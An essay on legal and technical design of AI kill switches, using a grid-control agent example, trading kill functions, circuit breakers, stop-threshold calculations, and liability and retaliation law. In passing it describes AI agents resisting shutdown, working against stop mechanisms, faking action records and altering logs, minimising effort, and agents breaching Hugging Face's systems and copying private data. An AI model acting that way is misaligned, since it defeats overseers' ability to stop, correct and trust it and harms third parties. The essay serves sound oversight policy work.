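At a trading firm, unlike at a hospital, software can do great damage while people are still discussing the problem. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock-trading firms, began using new software in its order-routing system. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, incoming orders activated a function that the firm had stopped using years before, and it kept sending orders to the market even after the incoming orders had been filled.

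In about 45 minutes, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and needed investors to rescue it.

Knight owned the software and could have disconnected it at any time without outside permission. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm had no adequate procedures to guide staff through such an incident. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

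Knight's legal authority was never in doubt, but a written rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards could have helped by sparing the person on duty a difficult decision. It would have been especially valuable because the firm's experts, like the doctors who were slow to call an emergency team, were trying to solve the problem themselves.

American rules already required brokers to control such risks. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to maintain limits that block erroneous orders, and orders above a set amount of money, before they reach an exchange. These limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the rule because the firm had not built adequate controls.

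Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet gone through. A firm's compliance staff must be able to use this function directly or be in contact at all times with someone who can. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader sent each order, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. An exchange must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks or cannot do so itself.

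These rules provide much of what AI laws lack: a tested technical means of stopping the system, a person who can be reached, prompt information and a second party who can act if the first fails. They would have limited Knight's losses but not reversed them, because a kill function does not undo trades already made. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. It is hard to know how often kill functions have prevented a disaster, because a firm that cancels its orders in time has little reason to announce it.

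### How closely an AI agent resembles these cases

| Case | Trained and licensed holder | Familiar kind of failure | Known safe state | One machine in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Yes | Usually | A landing, not an immediate halt | Yes |
| Ship's master | Yes | Usually | Depends on the weather and position | Yes |
| Nuclear operator | Yes | Usually, but not at Three Mile Island | Shutdown with continued cooling | Yes |
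| Grid operator | Yes | Usually | A stable grid with fewer customers | No |
| Ward nurse | Yes | Yes, but the early signs can be subtle | Calling for help is safe in itself | One patient |
| Trading firm | Partly | Not always | No open orders, though past trades remain | No |
| AI agent on the grid | Licensed for the grid at most, not for the agent | Often not | Depends on what it is doing | Often not |

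The broad discretion of pilots and nuclear operators is acceptable partly because a regulator has examined them first. The duty engineer may be certified to run a grid but know little about the agent. Gilinsky's objection applies to her, since someone who does not understand why a limit exists will have trouble judging when to depart from it. Her company could train and test her on the agent, but the developer may change its model every few months, and each change could make part of her training obsolete.

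When a failure is unfamiliar, serious worry alone should be enough for her to act, as it was for nurses in the MERIT hospitals. But unfamiliar failures will also lead to more mistakes. She should have wide discretion over the narrowest measures, such as closing the switching interface. A rule closer to the nuclear one would be better for the broadest measures, allowing them only if a second qualified person approves and no adequate narrower measure is immediately apparent.

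The safe state needs the most attention where stopping is itself dangerous. Perez points out that abruptly stopping a process plant, such as a chemical works, can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set sequence. Stopping the grid agent halfway through switching a line is similar. An agent that only drafts work schedules is more like the escalator, and an engineer could stop it at any time with little risk.

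Trading software comes closest to AI agents in speed and in the number of machines involved, so the rules on kill functions are probably the best model for the technical side of a grant. But faulty trading code does not try to defeat the kill function. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model and work against the mechanism meant to halt it. He concludes that the controls must include outer layers that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. The control room therefore needs a switch that cuts the agent's connection to the substations even if the agent still has its credentials, and an engineer who has practised using the switch.

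## When the evidence is good enough to stop

An engineer with a working switch and the authority to use it still has to decide whether a few strange commands justify stopping the agent. She may act too late if she waits for proof, but the agent will be useless if she stops it at every oddity. She can start with a simple calculation.

### Costs and probabilities

Suppose stopping the grid agent costs C, whether or not the agent is really dangerous. If the engineer leaves it running, there is a probability p that it will cause a loss H. The expected loss from leaving it running is p × H. She should therefore stop the agent when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as

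p > C/H

Suppose C is $20 million, covering delayed repairs, extra crews and lost factory output, and H is $2 billion, half the lowest American estimate for the 2003 blackout. The threshold is then 1 percent. If the probability is 5 percent, leaving the agent running has an expected loss of $100 million, five times the cost of stopping it.

The engineer can justify stopping the agent without believing it is probably dangerous. If she stopped it whenever the probability was 2 percent, 49 out of 50 stops would be unnecessary, and the policy would still save twice what it cost. A manager who judged her by how often she was right would push her to stop the agent far too rarely.

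The threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Cost of the stop | Loss it can prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown before any damage | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
| Shutdown after half the damage | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Shutdown in the middle of a switching sequence, with a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion outage | $120 million | $2 billion | 6% |
| Closing only the switching interface, which prevents half the damage | $200,000 | $1 billion | 0.02% |

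With these numbers, the engineer should close the interface on very slight evidence. The full shutdown costs $19.8 million more and prevents another $1 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile only when the probability is above about 2 percent.

She could also wait ten minutes for the developer to check the commands. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the agent is dangerous, and the check will show whether it is. If the agent is harmless, waiting saves the $20 million. If it is dangerous, she still has to pay for the stop, and the agent does some damage in the meantime. On average, waiting costs less than stopping at once if a dangerous agent would do less than 19 percent of the $2 billion damage in those ten minutes. If the chance of danger is 50 percent, that threshold falls to 1 percent. She therefore has time to call the developer if the fault is slow, but may not if it is fast, especially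 when she already strongly suspects danger.

The more often a monitor raises false alarms, the less likely it is that any one alarm is real. Suppose the agent becomes dangerous on one night in 10,000, and the monitor detects 99 percent of the dangerous nights but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the ordinary ones. Over 10,000 nights it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so after an alarm the probability that the agent is dangerous is about 1 percent, right at the threshold for a full shutdown. If false alarms were five times as common, the probability would be about 0.2 percent, and she should close the interface but leave the rest of the agent running while she looks for more evidence.

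No engineer will know these figures this exactly, because nobody has records of 10,000 nights with a new agent, and the developer may change the model before anyone collects them. The agent may also tamper with the evidence, so a clean log is weak reassurance if the agent could have written it. In a letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs.

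The formula is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. When Anthropic objected in June that other public models had abilities comparable to Fable's, it was partly arguing that withdrawing Fable would prevent little harm even if the danger was real. If a withdrawal can prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is ten times higher. C and H include everyone's losses, whereas the decision-maker may be thinking mainly of her own.

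### A precise rule or a broad standard

Legislators can write a trigger as a rule or as a standard. A rule specifies the triggering events in advance, such as a switching command to a substation with no scheduled work. A standard might allow a stop whenever the danger reasonably justifies it, and a court or regulator would decide afterwards what that meant. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule costs more to write, because legislators have to study the problem to settle the details. A standard costs more to apply, because each person it affects and the court have to work out what it requires. Rules therefore suit situations that arise often. If a rule cost $5 million more to write than a standard and saved $10,000 each time someone applied it, it would pay for itself after 500 uses.

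This reasoning favours a standard for AI emergencies on the scale of a regional blackout, because they are rare and may have little in common. But alerts about AI agents are common and someone has to respond to each one, so a rule is better for the first response, such as closing the interface. A standard is better for a decision to withdraw a model from everyone.

Speed is another reason to prefer a rule for the first response. People applying a standard during an emergency may spend an hour discussing what is reasonable while the agent keeps working. A standard also leaves the engineer unsure whether a court will later agree with her decision.

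Even precise wording doesn't always give a clear answer. One threshold in OpenAI's safety framework requires a model to find zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) "of all severity levels". An expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought it unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face met that test. He suggested a model might have to demonstrate a more severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

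A list of single events can also miss a gradual change. Perez says that in realistic settings, agents often go wrong through a series of small steps that each seem sensible. He cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A good trigger for the grid agent would therefore include patterns of commands as well as single commands. It would also include a general clause for serious dangers that nobody listed, like the one that let nurses in the MERIT trial call for help because they were worried.

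### Hard cases under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act combines a rule, a threshold of $100 million in damage, with a "loss-of-control scenario", which is closer to a standard. In either case, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred".

Suppose researchers discover on Monday that a certain message makes a widely used model send destructive commands, and criminals announce that they will send it on Friday. The harm is likely and could be enormous, but the Secretary could not order the developer to do anything because no incident has occurred. Under the text from the US House of Representatives, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, which cover this danger because they apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The developer might therefore have to be able to slow its model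 down on Monday, but the Secretary could not order it to do so until Friday. Using the same words in the emergency power would close this gap.

Britain's proposed last-resort clause, NC12, requires only that the minister have reasonable grounds for their belief, but on Monday nobody has grounds to believe any system has been compromised. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn took effect on 2 August, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commission does not have to wait for an incident, but its procedure might well take longer than four days.

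The text of NC12 from the UK Parliament defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing large-scale harm. A fixed phrase like this doesn't fit well with the C/H threshold, which divides the cost of stopping by the harm from the catastrophe. If closing a data centre would cost $100 million and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a probability of 0.1 percent would justify the closure, but few judges would call one chance in a thousand a reasonable likelihood. A better test would lower the required probability as the possible harm grows and raise it as the stop itself becomes more harmful.

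The American bill might not cover the July attack, which OpenAI said "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill excludes occurrences during red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, or during other structured testing.

There is a good argument that the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The sponsors also meant the bill to address the attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that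 its evaluation was still running. Congress could avoid the dispute by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The model responsible for most of the attack raises a separate problem, because OpenAI used it only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The text can also be read more broadly, because it defines a covered system only by the cost of computing power and puts the conditions about third parties and revenue in the definition of a covered company. A company that met those conditions through its public products might be answerable for its internal models too.

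However, a covered company must offer and earn revenue from "such technology", which a court might take to mean the particular model that caused the incident. On that reading, even the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol might not be covered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they copied private data from Hugging Face during the attack, but the model had only just been released to the public and had no revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that used its only model solely internally would not be covered on either reading. NC12 has a similar gap, because it applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Internal use can be more dangerous than public use. For example, OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products.

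The loss-of-control definition is also too broad. It covers any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, however minor the departure. It could apply if the grid agent skipped some routine checks to save effort. Perez cites a benchmark by Chen Chen and colleagues in which agents faced realistic, harmless tasks. The misalignment rate was 26 percent for effort minimisation, compared with about 16 percent for resisting shutdown. Read literally, the bill could require developers to report every case of effort minimisation within 15 days.

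The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so a lazy agent probably wouldn't lead to a shutdown. But thousands of trivial reports could hide a serious one, and a developer that failed to report could face a fine. Roll Call reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents are covered, but the text lets the Secretary, acting through the agency's director, update only the definitions of companies and systems. Officials therefore could not easily exclude trivial incidents. Congress should add a requirement that the unintended goal create a material risk of serious harm. NC12 avoids this problem because it requires a catastrophic risk.

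### Stops that need no human decision

American stock markets halt all trading at a fixed threshold, when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close. Regulators introduced these market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that regulators tightened the thresholds after a fall that did not trigger a halt, although the consensus was that it should have. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020) reports that the circuit breakers halted trading only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. They then did so on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

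A halt gives traders time to absorb news and find buyers. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges examined detailed trading data from March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before halts. This is the opposite of the "magnet effect" that critics worry about, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it and so trigger it. After the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

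The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy saw signs of a magnet effect, in that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. But it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days the market stabilised near the 7 percent level for most of the rest of the day.

On balance, the evidence suggests that circuit breakers calm markets. Prices reach the threshold only on days when they are falling fast, so a faster fall just before a halt doesn't show that the breaker caused it. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the breakers, which is a reason for some caution. Four halts in one month are also a small sample, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

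Circuit breakers have advantages that an automatic stop for AI agents would often lack. Everyone can see the index, a short halt is fairly safe, and trading resumes on a schedule. An AI agent might also show its own version of the magnet effect. If it could predict a cutoff, it might rush to finish a forbidden task or stay just below the level that triggers the stop. Perez cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a system that learns by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. The monitor should therefore rely on signals that the agent can neither see nor alter.

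OpenAI has said that its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also wrote to Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). In his reply, Casar gave the date of OpenAI's letter as 31 August and called the letter insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he wanted. Neither phrase specifies which issues are severe or how much of a system would be shut down.

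The company wants automation because its current process may be too slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause could take an hour. That is much faster than the five and a half hours it took on 19 July, but longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost over $460 million. The monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run.

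Automatic stops make most sense where a mistaken stop does little harm. Pausing a test only delays researchers, so OpenAI could let a monitor do it on fairly weak evidence. A monitor that could withdraw a model from every customer might cut off hospitals and electricity companies because of one false alarm. A person should decide on a stop that broad, unless the danger is moving too fast for a person to respond and operators have a tested fallback.

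### When a stopped system may run again

The evidence needed to restart a system differs from the evidence needed to stop it. Suppose most of the $20 million cost of stopping the grid agent comes from the initial disruption, and keeping it off costs another $1 million a day. Restarting is worthwhile only if the chance of the $2 billion loss that day is below 0.05 percent. A 0.5 percent risk, though too low to have justified the stop, is ten times that limit. Anyone who wants to restart the agent should therefore have to do more than cast doubt on the original alarm.

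Before restarting an agent, developers should explain what it did and demonstrate that it no longer does it under the same conditions. OpenAI's restart on 7 July failed this test. Its later approach was better because it reviewed each paused research workload separately before deciding whether it could resume, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

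OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the grid agent's daily risk was 1 percent, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.01 percent, low enough to restart the agent. The engineer would still need to know whether the controls would work as well on her grid, which is quite unlike a hacking test.

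The bills do little to settle who should judge this evidence. The Kill Switch Act sets no restart conditions, and NC12 sets some but does not specify who decides whether a data centre has met them.

Who approves a restart should depend on how much was stopped. The operations manager can reopen the switching interface. But if a developer has withdrawn a model from all its customers, a safety officer outside the team that built it should decide whether to bring it back, using test results from an independent evaluator. The team should not approve the model's return alone, because it has the most to gain from a quick restart.

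When the government orders a stop, the official responsible should write down the conditions for restarting, since that official knows what caused the concern. An independent evaluator should then check whether the company has met them. Otherwise, officials who fear blame for a second incident could keep adding conditions.

A restart can also happen in stages, as it did with Fable. The grid agent could begin by drafting schedules for the engineer to approve. If the schedules were sound, it could regain control of a few substations where staff can easily reverse a mistake, and later it could regain control of the rest.

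## Who pays for a mistaken stop or a failure to stop

In the grid example, stopping the agent is worthwhile for society once the chance of a $2 billion loss passes 1 percent. But the engineer won't bear that loss if the lights go out, or the $20 million cost of stopping an agent that turns out to be harmless. She will be thinking about her job, her reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, which may lead her to wait far longer than the public would want.

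### The engineer's own threshold

Suppose a mistaken stop costs the engineer c, and failing to stop a dangerous agent costs her h. If the agent is dangerous with probability p, leaving it running has an expected personal cost of p × h. Stopping it has an expected personal cost of (1 − p) × c, because people blame her for the stop only if the agent was harmless. She therefore does best for herself by stopping the agent only when

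p > c/(c + h)

| What the engineer faces | Size of c | She stops the agent above |
|---|---|---|
| More blame for a mistaken stop | Four times h | 80% |
| Equal blame for either mistake | Equal to h | 50% |
| A safe harbour for mistaken stops | A tenth of h | 9% |
| Almost complete protection | One ninety-ninth of h | 1% |
| Complete protection | Zero | 0% |

A ratio of four to one is quite plausible, because a stop is easier to trace to the engineer than a failure to stop. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, but investigators trace every mistaken stop to her and only one in four failures to stop, her threshold is 80 percent.

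The safe harbour helps a great deal, but with a 9 percent threshold she would still wait at a 5 percent chance of danger, when society would be far better off if she stopped the agent. With complete protection, she could stop it too readily, acting on a one-in-a-thousand suspicion at a cost of $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

The formula leaves out conscience, and many engineers would act to protect the public regardless of the consequences for themselves. It still helps in judging a law, because it separates protection for mistaken stops, which lowers c, from penalties for inaction, which raise h.

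### Dismissal and personal lawsuits

American employers can generally dismiss people without a good reason. Most states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, but its limits are uncertain. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), an armoured-truck driver left his truck to help a woman who was being chased by a man with a knife, which broke an absolute company rule. The company fired him, and the Washington Supreme Court held that the firing violated a public policy of encouraging people to save lives. The grid engineer could make a similar argument, but a few strange commands are much weaker evidence of danger than a man chasing someone with a knife.

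European law gives more protection to a worker who stops an AI agent she believes is dangerous. Under the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work, a worker who cannot reach her superior must be able to take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to herself or others, and must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless she was careless. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others from a danger she reasonably believed to be serious and imminent. An appeal tribunal has held that those others can include members of the public. The British act could protect her even if the stop was a mistake, because the test is whether her belief in the danger was reasonable. It would help her less if the agent seemed likely to cause only financial losses, or to do its damage over several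 weeks.

The engineer could also face a claim from an outsider. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes the "liability sink", in which the human nearest to an AI system bears the liability because that person is often the easiest to sue. Its main example is a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system. But a clinician often has insurance and a duty engineer usually does not, so a claimant would probably prefer to sue the engineer's employer. For the engineer, dismissal is likely to be a larger part of c than legal liability.

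### What the electricity company and its directors risk

How much the electricity company must pay for a mistaken stop depends mostly on its contracts. A factory that loses a day's production may have a claim if the company promised it an uninterrupted supply, but many supply terms exclude such losses. Negligence law is unlikely to cover those losses either. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors in England carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal ruined in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on four more batches it could not make while the power was off.

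People injured by a mistaken stop may also get nothing. In *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), which Perez cites, a man fell when a department store's escalator suddenly stopped. Maryland's highest court would not infer that the store had been negligent, since anyone could have pressed the emergency button.

Failing to stop can be more expensive. During the New York blackout of 1977, the regional power pool urged the operator at Consolidated Edison to cut off some customers, but he did not do so in time. The company's terms of supply protected it from claims for ordinary negligence, but a jury found it grossly negligent in a suit by a grocery chain, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981. The same court later rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase, because his landlord was the company's customer for the lighting there. The company therefore paid for a small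 part of the harm, and only because its negligence was gross.

Directors face little legal risk from a mistaken stop. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and with adequate information. Directors face more risk if they ignore a danger. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety and had not considered grounding the aircraft after the first crash. A Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The risk of such a claim gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system and discuss its reports, but the law puts little pressure on them to choose a shutdown.

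### Developers and the new EU product law

A developer can use its contracts to limit what it owes business customers for either mistake. Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that such limits, together with gaps in negligence and product-liability law, distance companies from the harm their AI products cause. But Bhargava told TechTarget that some American states will not accept a company's defence that it does not control the model.

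The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for consumers to claim compensation. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud services, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

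Suppose a defect in the grid agent causes a power surge that burns a man and destroys his refrigerator. He could claim compensation from the developer, whatever the terms of its contracts. The developer could not pay him less because the engineer should have stopped the agent, since the directive does not allow a reduction for someone else's act or omission. The developer would also be liable for a defect that appeared after release if the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it, as a developer can with a model on its own servers.

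The man might also claim from the electricity company, because the directive counts electricity as a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that a network company that changes the voltage of electricity counts as its producer.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The factory would therefore get nothing for lost production, whether the agent or the shutdown caused it. The directive raises the cost of leaving a dangerous system running by much more than the cost of a mistaken stop, which should lower the developer's threshold for shutting a system down.

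One EU provision could discourage developers from withdrawing a model. It requires courts to consider any recall or similar safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective, so a developer's lawyers might warn that a withdrawal would help people who sue over earlier harm. American federal courts generally don't allow later safety measures as proof of a defect, partly to avoid discouraging them. The EU should do the same for precautionary shutdowns.

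The new law will also take effect unevenly. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or an update may bring a model under the new rules. Each EU country must pass its own legislation. By June only Hungary had done so, and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Businesses that lose money still depend on national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Britain is only consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

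The RISE Act of 2025, a U.S. Senate bill, would give developers conditional immunity from civil liability for their products' errors. This kind of immunity lowers h, the developer's cost of failing to stop a system, rather than c, its cost of a mistaken stop. If the two costs were equal and the bill halved h, the developer's threshold for stopping would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

### The cloud company

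A cloud company's standard terms usually protect it when it cuts off a dangerous customer. Amazon's terms, for example, allow it to suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk for the service or for anyone else. A cloud company is less protected if it has to shut down a machine or building that other customers share, because it may have no right to suspend them.

The EU directive may add a further risk, because it covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A cloud company that cut off the service behind a home heart monitor might face a claim from an injured patient. But a company that leaves a harmful agent running will seldom owe anything if it did not know what the agent was doing. The company will probably wait for a request from its customer or an order from the government, since it has little to gain from a stop and risks a claim.

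### What a government order changes

A government order shifts much of the cost of a mistaken stop away from the company that obeys it. American sales law excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order "later proves to be invalid". Courts apply a similar principle to other contracts. The EU directive also provides a defence if a product's defect results from complying with legal requirements, though it is uncertain whether this would cover an emergency order.

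The excuse covers only the performance that the order makes impracticable. When Anthropic withdrew its models from all users in June, an American customer with guaranteed access could have argued that the directive concerned only foreigners, and Anthropic would have answered that it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

An informal request gives less protection than a written order. A developer that withdrew a model because an official asked it to by telephone might have no defence against a customer's claim unless its contract provided one. Its lawyers might tell it to wait for a written order, which would waste time in an emergency. Even a written order to the developer does not necessarily excuse the electricity company, which must rely on its own contracts if it then fails to supply its customers.

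An order to stop an AI system also raises the cost of not stopping it. The AI Kill Switch Act, as published by the US House of Representatives, would add large fines for not complying. A company's good-faith efforts to comply and its voluntary disclosure of a violation would count only in setting the size of the fine.

The government rarely owes compensation for a mistaken order unless a statute provides for it. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts seldom treat a temporary safety restriction as a taking. In March 1989, American inspectors reported finding cyanide in two Chilean grapes, and the government kept Chilean fruit off the market for several days. Growers and importers lost hundreds of millions of dollars and sued, alleging that the laboratory had made a mistake. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in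 1995, because the law shields officials' policy judgements from such lawsuits.

Overturning a decision in court does not guarantee compensation in Europe either. The European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a rival in 2013, and the EU's courts later annulled that decision because UPS had not been allowed to respond to part of the Commission's economic analysis. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022, finding that UPS had not shown that the error caused its loss.

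### Immunity, and whether it changes behaviour

Every American state has some form of Good Samaritan law, which protects people who volunteer help in an emergency from claims for ordinary negligence, but generally not for gross negligence. Many of these laws exclude people who already have a duty to help, so a duty engineer would need protection under a separate law.

Evidence that such laws change behaviour is mixed. Much of it concerns laws that protect people from prosecution for drug possession if they call for help with an overdose. *Opioid-Overdose Laws Association with Opioid Use and Overdose Mortality* (McClellan et al., 2018) linked these laws to about 15 percent fewer overdose deaths, but *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees et al., 2019) found no statistically significant effect. People may not know they are protected. When researchers in Washington State told opiate users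 about the new law there, 88 percent said they would now be more likely to call for help, though they might not do so in an actual overdose.

Engineers who fear dismissal are more like doctors who fear lawsuits than drug users who fear prison. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where American service members could not sue over their treatment but their families could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, without measurable harm to patients. Professionals seem to respond to legal protection, though the change here was small and these doctors did not become noticeably careless.

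Immunity can still protect people who stop a system carelessly or dishonestly. A 1996 American law protects online services that block objectionable material in good faith, and courts have applied it to security programs that block unwanted software. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to extend it to a security company that had allegedly blocked a rival's products to harm competition. A cloud company with its own AI models might suspend a rival's model for the same reason. A safe harbour should therefore exclude gross negligence and bad faith, and require a prompt report of the evidence behind the stop. It should cover the grid engineer when she takes the narrow measures in her written grant, even if her evidence is weak.

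### Protection from retaliation

Immunity from lawsuits would not stop the engineer's manager from firing her. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. According to Perez, these employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The laws do not protect employees for shutting down a system, and they do not cover staff at an electricity company.

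Railway law offers a better model. An American railway may not punish an employee who inspects equipment for refusing to authorise the use of equipment he believes, in good faith, is dangerous. The employee has to show only that the refusal contributed to the punishment. The railway must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished him anyway. A similar rule would help with quiet retaliation, which is otherwise hard to prove.

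An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might stop a system to gain protection. The railway rule deals with this reasonably well, because the company can still dismiss someone if it has good evidence of an unrelated reason for doing so. A law for AI should also require the employee to have had reasonable grounds for the stop, unless the stop was a measure the employee was allowed to take on weak evidence.

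Perez describes how California divided the authority to shut down refinery units after a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012. The state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An electricity company that did this would need to protect the employee as well as the operator, because a manager could punish the employee for raising the alarm.

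### Compensation from the state

Britain and the United States generally compensate farmers when officials destroy their healthy animals to contain a disease, partly so that farmers will report outbreaks quickly. A fund for AI shutdowns could similarly repay some of the losses of a developer wrongly ordered to withdraw a model, or of a factory that lost power. Britain's NC12 would have let the High Court order compensation in some cases.

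A company that expects compensation may take less care. The US Department of Agriculture paid some poultry farms for repeated outbreaks of bird flu, and in late 2024 it made further payments conditional on a farm's precautions against infection. A compensation fund for AI companies could likewise pay only those that had met their safety duties, and cover only part of the loss.

Compensation also affects the officials who order a stop. If a ministry had to pay for mistaken shutdowns from its own budget but paid nothing for failing to act, it would wait too long to order a stop. It would be better for a central fund to pay and for the ministry to explain each payment to the legislature, though this would not help an employee who fears for her job.

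### A duty to stop, with penalties

A penalty for failing to stop raises h, the engineer's own loss if she fails to stop the system when she should. Suppose a safe harbour has cut c, her loss from a mistaken stop, to a tenth of h, so that her threshold for stopping is 9 percent. A penalty that made h ten times as large would lower the threshold to about 1 percent, the right level for the grid. A further tenfold increase would lower it to 0.1 percent, and most of her stops would then do more harm than good.

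Banks can become overcautious when the law punishes inaction but not excessive caution. American law protects a bank from lawsuits when it reports a suspicious transaction, and regulators can fine it for failing to report one. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023. Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows how high fines can lead banks to report so much that investigators have trouble finding the important cases. Similarly, an engineer who shuts down an agent every week to avoid a penalty will exhaust her colleagues' patience.

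Weak penalties may not change what people do. Vermont can fine a person up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger. In *Rescue Without Law*, Hyman (2006) found no sign that the few American laws of this kind had changed how often people rescue others. He also found that confirmed cases of people refusing an easy rescue were very rare, so there may have been little for the laws to improve.

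A duty works best when its trigger is clear and the required step does little damage. The electricity company could discipline an engineer who ignores a switching command to a substation with no scheduled work, whether or not damage follows. The company would check every such event, so she could not rely on luck to avoid discipline. The penalty for a decision to withdraw a model from all customers should fall on the developer, and only if its decision was unreasonable given what it knew.

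### When the human in charge takes the blame

A duty can also give a company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine, and the nurse whose job was to catch the error gets the blame.

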